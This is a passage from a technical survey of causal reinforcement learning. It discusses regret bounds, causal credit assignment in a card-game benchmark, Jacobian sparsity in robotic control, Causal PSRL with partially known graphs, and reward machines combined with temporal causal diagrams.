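The ratio of the causal bound to the standard one is √(SZ/A), so the causal guarantee is better only if S × Z is smaller than A. This is a stricter condition than the one Lu and colleagues give, which is that their algorithm outperforms standard ones as long as Z is no larger than A. In the email example, the stricter condition holds for fewer than 2,187 customer states. With 100 states, the causal bound is about a fifth of the standard one, but with 10,000 states it is about twice as large. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual performance can differ.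 Lu and colleagues' second algorithm also splits the state into variables, which removes much of the dependence on S.

Lu and colleagues tested both algorithms in simulations with three adjustable variables and three yes-or-no key variables. Raising the number of settings per adjustable variable from three to seven increased the number of actions from 27 to 343, while the key variables still had only eight combinations. Regret after 5,000 episodes, averaged over ten runs, stayed roughly stable for the two causal algorithms as actions were added, but rose for their non-causal counterparts. The algorithm that used both kinds of structure did best. The simulated environments satisfied every assumption, and Lu and colleagues leave the effect of slightly wrong causal knowledge for future work.

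### Assigning credit in a card game

A graph can also help when the agent has plenty of experience but can't tell which of its actions mattered. *Magic: The Gathering* is a card game in which each player starts with 20 life points and usually wins by reducing the opponent's to zero. Players put down land cards, which provide the mana needed to play spells and creatures. One turn can involve 10 to 20 decisions, and a player may lose because of a mistake made many turns earlier. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which decisions contributed to the result.

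da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning for Complex Card Games*, built a benchmark around the game in May 2026. At each decision, the agent receives 3,077 numbers describing the part of the game it can see, and chooses from 478 actions, of which only 2 to 15 are usually legal. The benchmark includes an SCM that the researchers designed by hand from the strategic theory of the game. Six factors have arrows into the probability of winning:

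- card advantage (the player's cards in play minus the opponent's);
- board pressure (the difference in the strength of their creatures);
- tempo (how efficiently each player uses mana);
- life buffer (the difference in life points);
- threat density (the share of the player's cards in play that are threats);
- removal availability (whether the player holds a card that can remove an opposing one).

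Most of the equations are definitions. The life buffer is one life total minus the other, so no game could refute it. Only the last step could be false, because it assumes that the six factors determine the probability of winning through a weighted sum. A weighted sum can't express, for example, that a removal card is worth more when the opponent has a dangerous creature. People chose the variables, the arrows and the form of the equation, and the program learns the weights from finished games.

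The accompanying agent, CGFA-PPO, uses the SCM mainly in its critics. An ordinary PPO agent has one critic. If an action turns out better than the critic expected, the difference, called the advantage, is positive and the action becomes more likely. CGFA-PPO keeps this critic and adds one for each of the six factors. The reward for a factor's critic is the change in that factor at each step, so the life-buffer critic roughly predicts how much the difference in life points will improve by the end of the game. Each factor critic gives its own advantage Aₖ. The agent then blends them with the ordinary one:

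A_used(s, a) = (1 − g(s)) A_scalar(s, a) + g(s) Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(s, a)

A_scalar is the ordinary advantage. The weights wₖ add up to 1 and start from the weights in the SCM, but training can change them. A small network computes the gate g(s), a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the factors count in a given position.

Suppose the agent removes a dangerous creature but later loses the game. The ordinary advantage might be −0.1, which would make the move less likely in future. But the move improved the agent's position, so the weighted factor advantages might add up to 0.5. With the gate at 0.5, the blended advantage is 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, which makes the move more likely.

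A further term in training, the calibration loss, ties the factor critics to the SCM:

L_cal = −(1/K) Σₖ corr(Aₖ, εₖ)

K is the number of factors, here six, and εₖ is the change in factor k that the SCM predicts. The program computes εₖ by treating the action as an intervention on the SCM and re-evaluating its equations. For instance, playing a land sets the land variable and so changes the mana available next turn. Training lowers the loss, which reaches its minimum of −1 when the advantages and predictions are perfectly correlated. The term therefore rewards agreement with the hand-drawn model even where that model is wrong about the game.

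Both trained agents beat random play with all five decks, but neither was consistently better than the other. These are the shares of games won, with a simple scripted player for comparison:

| Deck | Random play | Scripted player | PPO | CGFA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azorius Control | 11.7% | 11.7% | 20.6% | 25.6% |
| Mono-Red Aggro | 34.4% | 78.3% | 67.8% | 70.6% |
| Boros Convoke | 37.2% | 67.8% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
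| Dimir Midrange | 27.2% | 29.4% | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| Domain Ramp | 7.2% | 19.4% | 20.6% | 12.2% |

CGFA-PPO did better than ordinary PPO on two decks and worse on three, averaging 42.3% across the five against 43.7% for ordinary PPO. These results come from only two seeds per agent and deck, with 30 games against each opponent, although the full protocol calls for seven seeds and 300 games. The 95% interval for CGFA-PPO with Azorius Control runs from 11.7% to 40.0%. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe the statistical tests as exploratory, and there are too few runs to tell whether the graph helps or hurts.

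The researchers also tested the agent with parts switched off, using only the Mono-Red deck. Ordinary PPO won 68.3% of its games, and a network as large as CGFA-PPO's but without the causal parts won 69.4%. The full agent won 70.6%, as did a version without the gate. Removing the calibration loss raised the figure to 73.3%. The differences are too small to rank these versions, and they give no sign that calibration improves play. A separate agent, which learned to predict changes in the causal variables and used the predictions when choosing actions, won only 25.6%, less than random play.

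The factor critics do record which factors drove each update, which is useful for explaining the agent. In the Mono-Red runs, most of the credit went to the life buffer, which is not very surprising for an aggressive deck that wins by reducing the opponent's life to zero. The difference in scale may also have contributed, since the life buffer can range from −20 to 20 and tempo only from −1 to 1.

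A bad arrow in the graph does less lasting harm in this design than with an input mask, because training can lower the weight of a useless factor or lower the gate until the agent is close to ordinary PPO. A masked network cannot recover an input that the designer blocked.

### Giving a robot the answer instead of the graph

Some results appear to favour causal graphs, but the gain comes from giving the agent a fact that the graph would only have helped it find. Dcruz, Mahoney and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation of Robot Dynamics in Unknown Environments*, report that causal knowledge made training at least 24.5% faster. In their simulation, a robot on a 20 × 20 grid has to reach a trapped person inside a closed room. Whether an object around the room moves when pushed depends on its texture and, in the hardest version, also on its shape.

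Dcruz and colleagues tested a program that infers such links from data, but in a separate experiment. For the training comparison, they assumed that the program had succeeded and gave the "causal" robot each object's movability as an extra input. The other robot saw each object's type and had to learn which types would move. A graph with an arrow from texture to movability would have given the causal robot less information, because it doesn't specify whether rough or smooth objects move. The comparison therefore measures the value of knowing which objects move, which is the most that a correct graph and its equations could provide here.

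The 24.5% comes from the hardest version. The informed robot met the stopping criterion after about 151 million steps, while the other had not met it when training ended at 200 million. The gap is at least 49 million steps, or 24.5% of 200 million, because nobody knows how much longer the second robot would have needed. Dcruz and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different seeds, so part of the gap could be luck. When they tested both robots, as trained at 151 million steps, on nine random layouts, the informed one reached the goal 70% of the time and the other 60%, a difference of about one layout.

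The extra input helped most when there were many objects to avoid, and its benefit was less clear in easier versions. With 18 objects that varied in shape and texture, but whose movability depended only on texture, the informed robot reached the goal in 98% of cases and the other robot in 76%. With six objects, the success rates were 100% and 94%, and the informed robot took longer on average.

The robot's rooms, like the card game and the pole-balancing tasks, are simulated. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) found no real-world system that learns online and explicitly uses a causal graph to learn faster. It calls for clearly justified graphs, tests of how much the results depend on them, and algorithms that use such knowledge to learn from measurably less data.

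### How many arrows are missing in practice

A graph saves data only if arrows are missing. Reducing 20,480 numbers to 80 required each variable to have three parents out of a possible eleven. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2026) checked how often robotic tasks have this structure. For eight standard tasks in a physics simulator, they computed the Jacobian, a grid of numbers showing how each variable at the next step responds to a tiny change in each variable at the present step. If an entry is zero in every possible state, the graph has no arrow between those two variables.

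They recorded the movements of trained agents, with some added randomness, and counted the state-to-state entries that were zero at every recorded step:

| Task | State variables | Entries that were always zero |
|---|---|---|
| BallInCup | 8 | 0 of 64 (0%) |
| CartpoleBalance | 4 | 0 of 16 (0%) |
| FingerSpin | 6 | 0 of 36 (0%) |
| FingerTurnEasy | 6 | 0 of 36 (0%) |
| CheetahRun | 18 | 17 of 324 (5.25%) |
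| WalkerRun | 18 | 17 of 324 (5.25%) |
| SwimmerSwimmer6 | 16 | 30 of 256 (11.72%) |
| ReacherHard | 4 | 3 of 16 (18.75%) |

In every task, every action-to-state entry was nonzero at least some of the time, so each motor could affect each state variable within a single step. There could be even fewer missing arrows than the table shows, because an entry that was zero throughout the recordings might be nonzero elsewhere.

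The 17 zeros in the two running tasks are what one would expect if the robot's position along the track had no effect on its other 17 variables. A graph that recorded this would remove one input from most of the small models and leave the other 17, far more than three parents per variable. This also confirms that joint-by-joint masks like those in FactoredRL do not describe the physics of a running robot.

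Many other entries were zero only some of the time. In FingerTurnEasy, where a robotic finger turns an object by pushing it, some entries were zero for 40% of the steps and others for 85%, because the finger and the object affect each other only when they touch. In BallInCup, where a ball hangs from a cup on a string, more entries are zero while the string is slack. These patterns usually last for several steps and then change abruptly when contact begins or ends.

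Ordinary networks do not learn this structure well on their own. When Pandaram and colleagues trained a simple two-layer network to predict the next state, its Jacobian had far fewer zeros than the true Jacobian, even when the true Jacobian was also used as a training target. A general penalty on large entries produced more zeros but made the predictions worse. Training on the true Jacobian barely changed prediction accuracy, so knowing exactly which variables matter at each moment did little for one-step prediction on these tasks. It might help over longer sequences, where errors accumulate.

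The measurements come from only eight tasks, all involving bodies whose parts are physically connected. Any influence larger than a trillionth counts as an arrow, so some arrows can be too weak to matter for control. Lange and Kording's claim that most events have few causes was about things like cats and vases, whereas the variables here are joint angles and speeds. A warehouse robot's graph over boxes, shelves and doors might well have few arrows even though the graph of its arm has nearly every possible arrow.

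For a task like FingerTurnEasy, a single fixed graph that includes every arrow that is ever active is correct, but it is so dense that it hardly reduces the data the learner needs. A graph that leaves out the arrows between finger and object because they are inactive most of the time fails during contact, which is the only time the finger can turn the object. Pandaram and colleagues warn that a prior that is too strong can block important interactions in this way.

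Another option is to let the arrows depend on the state, as they already do for the door in the key task. If we record the door's four parents as yes-or-no facts (whether the door is open, whether the agent has the key, whether it is at the door and whether it chooses "open"), the door's table has 16 rows, which fall into three cases. In eight rows, the door is already open and stays open whatever the other three facts are, so the arrow from the key has no effect. In one row, the door is shut and the agent is at the door, has the key and chooses "open", so the door opens. In the other seven, the door stays shut.

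Someone who knows how the door works can state those three cases as easily as they can draw the arrows. Few people could do the same for a finger pushing an object, where the arrows appear and disappear as contact starts and stops. In such cases, a designer may do better to fix only the arrows they are certain of and let the agent learn the rest, as methods for partial graphs do.

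## Learning when only part of the environment graph is known

An agent with a partial graph has to act before it knows all the ways the variables affect each other. In *Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023) build on posterior sampling to handle this case. With their algorithm, Causal PSRL, the agent lists the graphs that contain the known arrows, acts as if one of them were true, and updates its confidence in each graph as evidence comes in.

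### Posterior sampling

Suppose the room has two locked doors, both leading to the goal, and each lock works only some of the time. For each door, the agent keeps a count of "opened" and a count of "stayed shut", both starting at 1. The two counts define a distribution over the lock's success rate. When both are 1, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After eight openings in ten attempts, the counts are 9 and 3, the average rate is 0.75, and most of the probability lies between 0.5 and 0.95.

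Before each attempt, the agent draws a success rate for each door from these distributions and goes to the door with the higher draw. If the left door has opened eight times in ten and the agent has never tried the right door, the right door gets the higher draw a quarter of the time. If the right door then opens only twice in ten attempts, the agent almost never goes back to it. This rule, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes the agent explore without a separate instruction to do so.

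Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, or PSRL, applies the rule to whole environments. The agent starts with a distribution over possible MDPs, the prior, which experience turns into the posterior. Each episode has four steps:

1. Draw one complete MDP from the current distribution.
2. Compute the best policy for that MDP, as if it were the real one.
3. Follow the policy for one episode.
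4. Use Bayes' rule to update the distribution with what happened.

Given the agent's data so far, the true MDP and the drawn one have the same probability distribution, so their best achievable returns are equal on average. The agent's expected loss is therefore the expected difference between its policy's return in the drawn MDP and its return in the true one. If a draw overrates the right door, the agent goes there and collects data that correct the estimate.

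*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) uses this fact to prove that plain PSRL is close to optimal. As episodes accumulate, its average regret grows no faster than the best worst-case rate for any algorithm, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The proof covers every prior, including those in which evidence about one part of the environment changes the agent's beliefs about another. For example, if the graph has no arrow from wall colour to door, what the agent learns about doors in red rooms also changes its beliefs about doors in blue rooms.

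A prior can include what people know, but few people can write their knowledge as a probability distribution. Mutti and colleagues give the example of a doctor choosing a series of treatments. The doctor can easily say that a drug affects blood pressure, but would struggle to write a distribution over all the ways a patient might respond.

### Counting the graphs that fit

When the agent stands at the door and chooses "open", whether the door is open afterwards might depend on whether it was already open, whether the agent holds the key, the colour of the walls and the temperature. These four candidates form 2⁴ = 16 possible parent sets. If the designer also says that at most three of the candidates matter, that rules out only the set of all four, which leaves 15.

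If the designer knows that the key matters, every parent set must contain it. Each set can also include at most two of the other three candidates, so 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 sets remain. If the designer also knows that the door's present state matters, 3 sets remain: those two parents alone, those two with wall colour, and those two with temperature.

A complete graph needs a parent set for every variable. Suppose a second variable, whether the agent still has the key afterwards, has the same four candidates and the same limit. Any set for the door can go with any set for the key, so the numbers multiply:

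| Known arrows into each variable | Parent sets for one variable | Graphs for two variables |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 225 |
| 1 | 7 | 49 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |

In general, with d candidates, a limit of Z parents and η known ones, the number of sets for one variable is

C(d − η, 0) + C(d − η, 1) + … + C(d − η, Z − η),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n.

Causal PSRL accepts only arrows that are present as input and treats every missing arrow as unknown. If a designer were sure that wall colour doesn't affect the door, deleting colour from the candidates would shorten the list almost as much, from 15 sets to 8, but the published algorithm has no input for this.

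### Causal PSRL step by step

The algorithm takes the known arrows and the limit Z as input. It sets up its beliefs in steps 1 and 2, then repeats steps 3 to 7 in every episode:

1. For each variable, list every parent set that contains the known parents and has at most Z members.
2. Give the sets equal weight. Build a table for each one, with a row for every combination of the parents' values, and start every count in it at 1.
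3. Draw one parent set for each variable, with chances proportional to the weights. Together, the sets form a graph.
4. Draw the probabilities in that graph's tables from their counts, as with the two locks.
5. Compute the best policy for the resulting factored MDP.
6. Follow it for one episode in the real environment.
7. Add the new observations to the tables of every parent set, and multiply each set's weight by the probability it gave to what happened.

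Every arrow runs from the present step to the next, so no combination of arrows can form a loop, and the algorithm can draw each variable's parents separately. In the two-variable example with no known arrows, it stores 15 + 15 = 30 weights instead of 225.

The agent learns arrows in step 7. Suppose it tries the door with the key four times in red rooms and four times in blue ones, and the door opens every time. Under the set {key}, all eight attempts are in one row. The first opening has a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4 and so on, and the product is 1/9. Under {key, colour}, each colour has its own row, and the four openings in each row have a combined probability of 1/5, so the product is 1/25. The weight of {key} is now 2.8 times that of {key, colour}. If the door had opened every time in red rooms and never in blue ones, the probabilities would have been 1/630 for {key}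 and 1/25 for {key, colour}, and the weight of {key, colour} would be 25 times that of {key}.

Two slips in the paper affect implementation. The pseudocode requires fewer than Z parents, while the definition of the limit and the proof allow up to Z. The printed formula for the weights adds 1 to both the count and the total, so each outcome in an untried yes-or-no row gets 2/3 instead of 1/2. This would favour large parent sets, which have more untried rows.

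### Regret and the known arrows

Mutti and colleagues measure performance by Bayesian regret:

BR(K) = E[ Σₖ ( V(π\*) − V(πₖ) ) ], summed over K episodes.

V(π) is the expected reward of policy π over one episode in the true environment, π\* is the best policy and πₖ is the agent's policy in episode k. If the best policy earns 0.9 per episode and the agent's first three policies earn 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, its regret so far is 0.7. The E is an average over environments drawn from the prior and over chance during learning. This average is a suitable measure for a doctor with many patients but, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out, average regret can be low even if the algorithm learns slowly in some environments.

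The simplified result for Causal PSRL is that regret grows in proportion to

√(K / 2^η),

leaving out constants, logarithms and the other features of the task. Four times as many episodes double the total regret, so the average loss per episode halves. The degree of prior knowledge, η, is the number of known parents of the variable with the fewest. Raising it by one divides this rate by √2, or about 1.4. If the designer knows three arrows into the door and none into the key, η is 0.

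The full theorem has two terms:

BR(K) = Õ( ( H^(5/2) N^(1+Z/2) d_Y + √(H 2^(d_X − η)) ) √K )

Õ again leaves out constants and logarithms. H is the number of steps in an episode, N the number of values each variable can take, d_Y the number of state variables, and d_X the number of state and action variables together. The first term of the bound comes from learning the probabilities once the graph is known, and the second from finding the graph. Prior knowledge lowers only the second term, so the first, which the simplified rate leaves out, remains even if the designer supplies every arrow.

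The second term uses 2^(d_X − η) as the number of parent sets per variable. In the four-candidate example, this gives 16, 8 and 4, close to the true counts of 15, 7 and 3. With eleven candidates and a limit of three parents, it gives 2,048, 1,024 and 512, while the true counts are 232, 56 and 10. Known arrows can therefore shorten the search much more than you would expect from the theorem.

The theorem has several conditions:

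- the true environment comes from the prior, so every supplied arrow is true;
- each state variable has at most Z parents, and the learner knows Z;
- every variable takes one of N separate values;
- no hidden variable affects two of the visible ones;
- no arrows connect variables within the same step;
- the reward is a sum of parts, one per state variable, each depending only on that variable's parents;
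- the agent can compute the exact best policy for any environment it draws.

### Experiments

Mutti and colleagues first tested Causal PSRL on random environments with six state variables and three action variables, all binary, which gives 64 states and 8 actions. Each state variable had two to five parents, and the algorithm was given two of them. Over 500 episodes of 100 steps each, Causal PSRL had much lower regret than plain PSRL, which had no graph, and came close to a version given the whole graph. A full transition table for these tasks has 32,256 free parameters, while a factored one with five parents per variable has 192.

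The other test was Taxi, a standard game in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. On a 3 × 3 grid, plain PSRL and Causal PSRL eventually found a good policy. On a 5 × 5 grid, Causal PSRL found one, but plain PSRL was still losing reward at a steady rate after 400 episodes. Mutti and colleagues had no complete true graph for Taxi, so they could not include a fully informed learner.

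These results show that learning with a partial graph can work, but the known arrows may contribute little. In a further experiment on the random tasks, with 20 runs per setting, the researchers supplied one, two, three or four known parents per variable, and regret barely changed. Unlike plain PSRL, causal PSRL also had the information that the state splits into variables and that each variable has at most five parents. Those two facts probably account for most of the gap between the methods. A run with no known arrows would help settle this, but the paper does not report one.

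Mutti and colleagues explain that the first term of the theorem dominates because the tasks are so small. With two known parents, that term is 60,000 times the second. If the other numbers stayed the same, the second would exceed it only if each variable had about 39 candidate parents beyond the known ones. The bound is also very loose. Even without constants and logarithms, it allows a regret of about 150 million over 500 episodes, although an agent that earns at most 1 per step can't have a regret above 50,000.

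Goo and Hong's theorem also covers Causal PSRL, because drawing a graph and then its probabilities is equivalent to one draw from a single prior over MDPs. The main term of their bound is √(SAH³K), for S states and A actions. This term does not depend on the graph, and for these tasks it is 300 times smaller than the main term of Mutti and colleagues' bound. Above about 30 yes-or-no variables, Mutti and colleagues' term is the smaller one, because S × A doubles with each added variable. A guarantee that uses the graph is therefore more useful in large problems, which the experiments did not include.

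### The graph left over after training

Causal PSRL draws a graph in every episode. Mutti and colleagues prove that after enough episodes, a graph picked at random from the run contains all the true arrows with high probability. It may also contain false ones, because an unnecessary parent does not reduce reward once its table has enough data. A missing arrow in this graph is therefore evidence that one variable does not directly affect another, but the presence of an arrow is only weak evidence that it does. The weights in step 7 favour smaller sets that predict equally well, so the graphs may contain fewer false arrows in practice than the proof allows.

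The proof holds even if a parent is uninformative by itself. Suppose a door opens when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is up half the time at random. Neither switch alone predicts the door, so testing each switch against the door separately would miss both arrows. Causal PSRL can find them because it weighs whole sets of parents.

The proof assumes that leaving out any true arrow lowers the best achievable reward by more than some amount ε. An arrow from a switch to a lamp that nobody needs fails this condition. An agent can behave well with a wrong graph, as in the barley problem. The number of episodes needed is of order H⁵ d_Y² 2^(d_X − η) / ε², or about 46 trillion for the random tasks with two known parents and ε = 1.

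An agent may not need the whole graph to act well. *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (2024) proves that, for one-step decisions with an unknown graph and hidden common causes, finding part of the graph is enough for the average loss per decision to shrink towards zero.

### When a supplied arrow is false

Causal PSRL can never drop a supplied arrow, because every parent set on its list includes that arrow's source. If the limit leaves room for the true parents too, the harm is modest. Suppose the designer wrongly says that wall colour affects the door, whose true parents are the key and the door's own present state. The set of all three is on the list, so the agent can still learn how the door works, although the extra parent doubles the size of the door's table.

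A false arrow causes an error the agent can't correct when it takes a place that a true parent needs. If the lock also freezes in cold weather, the door has three true parents. Colour takes one of the three places, so no set on the list contains all three parents. The correct model therefore has probability zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. The agent may learn that the door sometimes sticks, but not that the key works only in a warm room.

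If the designer reverses an arrow, the agent can still discover the true one. For example, if the designer says that the room's temperature switches on the heater, the heater's table gets a useless parent, but the agent can learn that the heater warms the room.

Mutti and colleagues left the problem of wrong priors for future work. An obvious remedy is to give parent sets without the supplied arrow a small weight instead of deleting them. In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) worked out how such weights affect regret in a simple case with one-step decisions. If the true model has prior probability p, worst-case regret after T decisions is of order √(T/p) when the prior is poor and √((1 − p)T) when it is good. A designer who puts 95% on the right model gets a bound of about 0.22√T. If the other model is the true one, p is 0.05 and the bound is about 4.5√T. If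 the designer had put 100% on the wrong model, p would be 0 and the bound would be infinite.

The small weight must still be large enough for the agent to explore. In an example from *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), safe options give an average reward of 1/2 and a risky one actually gives 3/4. The agent's prior gives each risky option only a 1/T² chance of being that good. Over T decisions, the agent will almost certainly never try one, so it gets 1/4 less reward per decision than it could.

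*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) bounds the loss from a slightly wrong prior at about n²ε over n decisions, where ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the wrong and right priors give to any event. If each of 100 decisions is worth at most 1, the bound is about 10 when ε = 0.001, but about 100 when ε = 0.01, which is everything the agent could earn. The bound therefore guarantees little when the designer supplies a false arrow as certain.

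Other methods let data override supplied arrows, but without posterior sampling. *CASSANDRA* (2026) scores each graph by how well it fits the data, how few arrows it has and how plausible a language model rates it, then keeps the highest-scoring one. *PRCD-MAP* (2026), which finds graphs in recorded data, learns how much weight to give its prior. Arrows from a language model raised its accuracy score by 0.067 on air-quality data and 0.089 on medical data, compared with using no prior. The score stayed about the same on traffic data, where the variables were anonymous and the language model had no basis for suggesting arrows. Combining a learned prior weight with Causal PSRL would address the main weakness of Causal PSRL, but neither paper tests that combination.

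### Relaxing the other conditions

Exact planning is the hardest condition to meet in a large task. A graph makes the tables small, but the agent still has to find a good action for every state, and twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million states. Finding the exact best policy for a factored MDP is intractable in general, so a practical version would need approximate planning, which the theorem doesn't cover. Goo and Hong also assume exact planning and exact draws from the posterior. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a more practical but less statistically rigorous version of PSRL for language models, in which a written summary of what the agent knows and doesn't know replaces the posterior.

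Hidden common causes do different amounts of harm depending on what they affect. Mutti and colleagues consider three cases:

- If the hidden cause affects only present variables, the regret bound still holds.
- If it affects two next-step variables, modelling the transitions can become harder. The key that snaps in the lock is an example.
- If it affects a present variable and a next-step one, the present state may no longer be enough to predict what comes next. An unrecorded cold spell that frosts the window now and freezes the lock a moment later would do this.

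Azizi, Boeken and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging diverse offline data in POMDPs with unobserved confounders*, deal with hidden causes in a log that the agent receives before training. They assume that the hidden cause takes a fresh random value at every step. If action a has probability b in the log and succeeds with probability q when taken, then

qb ≤ P(success | do(a)) ≤ 1 − (1 − q)b.

In the log where the player tried only straight keys, with a fresh key each time, b = ½ and q = 1, so the true success rate must lie between ½ and 1. It is ½. Their algorithm, which uses no partial graph, removes environments outside such limits from the prior and then runs PSRL. In three small simulated tasks, with five runs each, it had lower regret than PSRL without the log, mostly because it did better in early episodes.

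Variables such as speed and angle are continuous, so they do not meet the condition that each variable takes one of N separate values. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret bound for continuous states whose values have no upper or lower limit. Its prior is a distribution over smooth functions and does not include a causal graph.

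The limit on parents is a guess in most applications. If it is too low, the list excludes the true graph, and if it is too high, the agent has more sets to consider and larger tables to fill. Mutti and colleagues suggest setting it from expert knowledge or tuning it. Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure*, learn the graph without arrows supplied by humans but also assume a known limit. They argue that the learner could start with a low limit and raise it, provided that too low a limit noticeably reduces reward.

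A limit that is too low can still be useful. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (2024) analyses environments that split into small parts only approximately. Ignoring weak influences introduces an error that more data won't remove, but it also reduces the data the learner needs. This is worthwhile if the error is within the accuracy the designer requires.

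Causal PSRL also assumes that the same graph applies at every step. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning on Graphs* (Robert, Faisal and Pike-Burke, 2025) allows the arrows to change from step to step, but the designer must supply all of them in advance. In simulated wind farms with six and nine turbines, where each turbine slows the wind for those behind it, the paper's algorithm had much lower regret than plain PSRL. Part of the gain came from using one table for all turbines with the same number of upwind neighbours. Robert and colleagues note that learning a changing graph, as Causal PSRL learns a fixed one, would require another layer of inference.

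## Combining a graph of what can happen with a specification of the task

The environment graphs described so far link one time step to the next, but people also know facts that span many steps, such as that nobody who goes through a one-way door can come back. In *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment*, Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2024) let a designer write such facts as a temporal causal diagram, a graph of which events must or cannot follow which others. The designer specifies what earns reward in a separate reward machine, and a program combines the two before training.

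The main example is a 5 × 5 grid where the agent has to bring a drink to an office. Good coffee earns a reward of 1, but one time in ten the coffee machine makes bad coffee, which earns 0.1. Soda always earns 1. However, the agent can reach the soda only through a one-way door, and a flower pot blocks the only path from there to the office. An agent that walks into the pot is stuck until the episode ends.

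### Reward machines

In a standard MDP, the reward depends only on the present state and action. A reward for delivering coffee also depends on where the agent has been, so it can't be defined this way if the state is just the agent's position. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues proposed describing such tasks with a small finite-state diagram in *Reward Machines* (2020). They point out that somebody has to program the reward anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent.

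A reward machine has a start state, rules for moving between states when certain events happen, and a reward for each move. A labelling function, which the designer also provides, turns each step of the agent into the set of events that just happened, such as "coffee" or "office". Because the coffee machine is unreliable, Corazza and colleagues use a probabilistic reward machine, in which one event can lead to different states:

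| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drink | coffee | Good coffee (90%) or bad coffee (10%) | 0 |
| No drink | soda | Soda | 0 |
| Good coffee | office | Finished | 1 |
| Bad coffee | office | Finished | 0.1 |
| Soda | office | Finished | 1 |

Other events don't change the reward machine's state. The policy receives both this state and the agent's position, so it can send an agent that has a drink to the office and one that doesn't to the coffee machine. A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't express every rule. For example, it can't keep an unlimited count of the agent's visits to a room.

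The training algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), learns a table of expected returns for each state of the machine. It uses each step the agent takes to update all the tables. An agent that walks to the office empty-handed therefore also learns how to get there with coffee.

Without discounting, the reward machine gives coffee a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 and soda a value of 1. Soda looks better because the machine contains no information about doors or flower pots.

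### Temporal causal diagrams

Paliwal, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Causal Diagrams*, introduced the diagrams that supply this information. Each node is a formula about events, and an arrow from one formula to another means that whenever the first is true, the second must be true as well. The office example needs the symbol ¬ for "not" and two operators from temporal logic:

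- G ψ ("always") means that ψ holds now and at every later step.
- ψ W χ ("weak until") means that ψ holds until χ happens, or forever if χ never happens.

The diagram has two arrows:

- soda → (¬office W pot): after the soda, the agent can't reach the office before it hits the flower pot.
- pot → G ¬office: after the flower pot, the agent can never reach the office.

Together, they imply that an agent that takes the soda never reaches the office.

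In a temporal causal diagram, each arrow rules out some sequences of events. A missing arrow rules out nothing, whereas in an ordinary causal graph it rules out a direct influence. If a designer forgets to include the arrow for a one-way door in a temporal causal diagram, the agent is left to explore a dead end, but the diagram doesn't give it false information.

The word "causal" also has a weaker meaning here. The door and the flower pot, not the soda, block the agent's way to the office. If somebody handed the agent a soda at the start, it could walk to the office, and the first arrow would be false. The arrow describes a regularity of this building and doesn't predict the result of every intervention. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, a later paper on a related method, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) say that they use "causal" more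 narrowly than researchers who work with interventions.

### Combining the two

The program combines the diagram and the reward machine in four steps, then trains the agent with QRM.

**1. Turn the diagram into an automaton.** An automaton is a finite-state machine like the reward machine, but without rewards. It reads the events and tracks which sequences are still possible. This one needs three states: "open" at the start, "closed" once the agent has taken the soda or hit the pot, and "impossible" if it then reaches the office anyway. No event leads out of "impossible". (Corazza and colleagues draw one automaton for each arrow, with four and three states. Running them side by side and merging the states that behave alike gives these three.)

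**2. Form the product.** Each state of the combined machine is a pair, such as "soda, closed". Five reward-machine states and three automaton states make 15 pairs. On each event, both parts of the pair move at once. The combined machine gives the original rewards, except that any move into "impossible" earns

m = −1 − (largest reward, ignoring signs) − (highest value of any state in the original reward machine).

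Both terms are 1 in the office, so m = −3. This value is low enough that a calculation of the best possible return never includes an impossible move.

**3. Compute the best and worst cases.** The best-case value of a machine state u is

v(u) = max over events ℓ of Σ P(u′ | u, ℓ) × (r(u, ℓ, u′) + γ v(u′)),

where u′ is the next state and the sum covers all possible next states. The calculation assumes that the agent can make any event happen next, so it needs no map of the building. For the worst case, the program reverses the sign of every original reward, leaves m at −3, repeats the calculation and reverses the sign of the result.

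4. The program marks any state where both values are zero as the end of an episode, because the agent's actions from there can't change its return.

These are the results for the office, ignoring discounting:

| Drink | Way to the office | Best case | Worst case | Episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Open | 0.91 | 0 | Continues |
| Good coffee | Open | 1 | 0 | Continues |
| Bad coffee | Open | 0.1 | 0 | Continues |
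| Any or none | Closed | 0 | 0 | Ends |

The worst case is 0 in the first three rows because the agent might never go to the office. The starting value is 0.91 instead of 1 because the soda route no longer counts.

The worst case matters in tasks with penalties. Suppose an agent can no longer earn reward but can still lose 1 by breaking a vase, so its best case is 0 and its worst is −1. If the program ended the episode there, the agent would escape the penalty and might learn to seek out that state.

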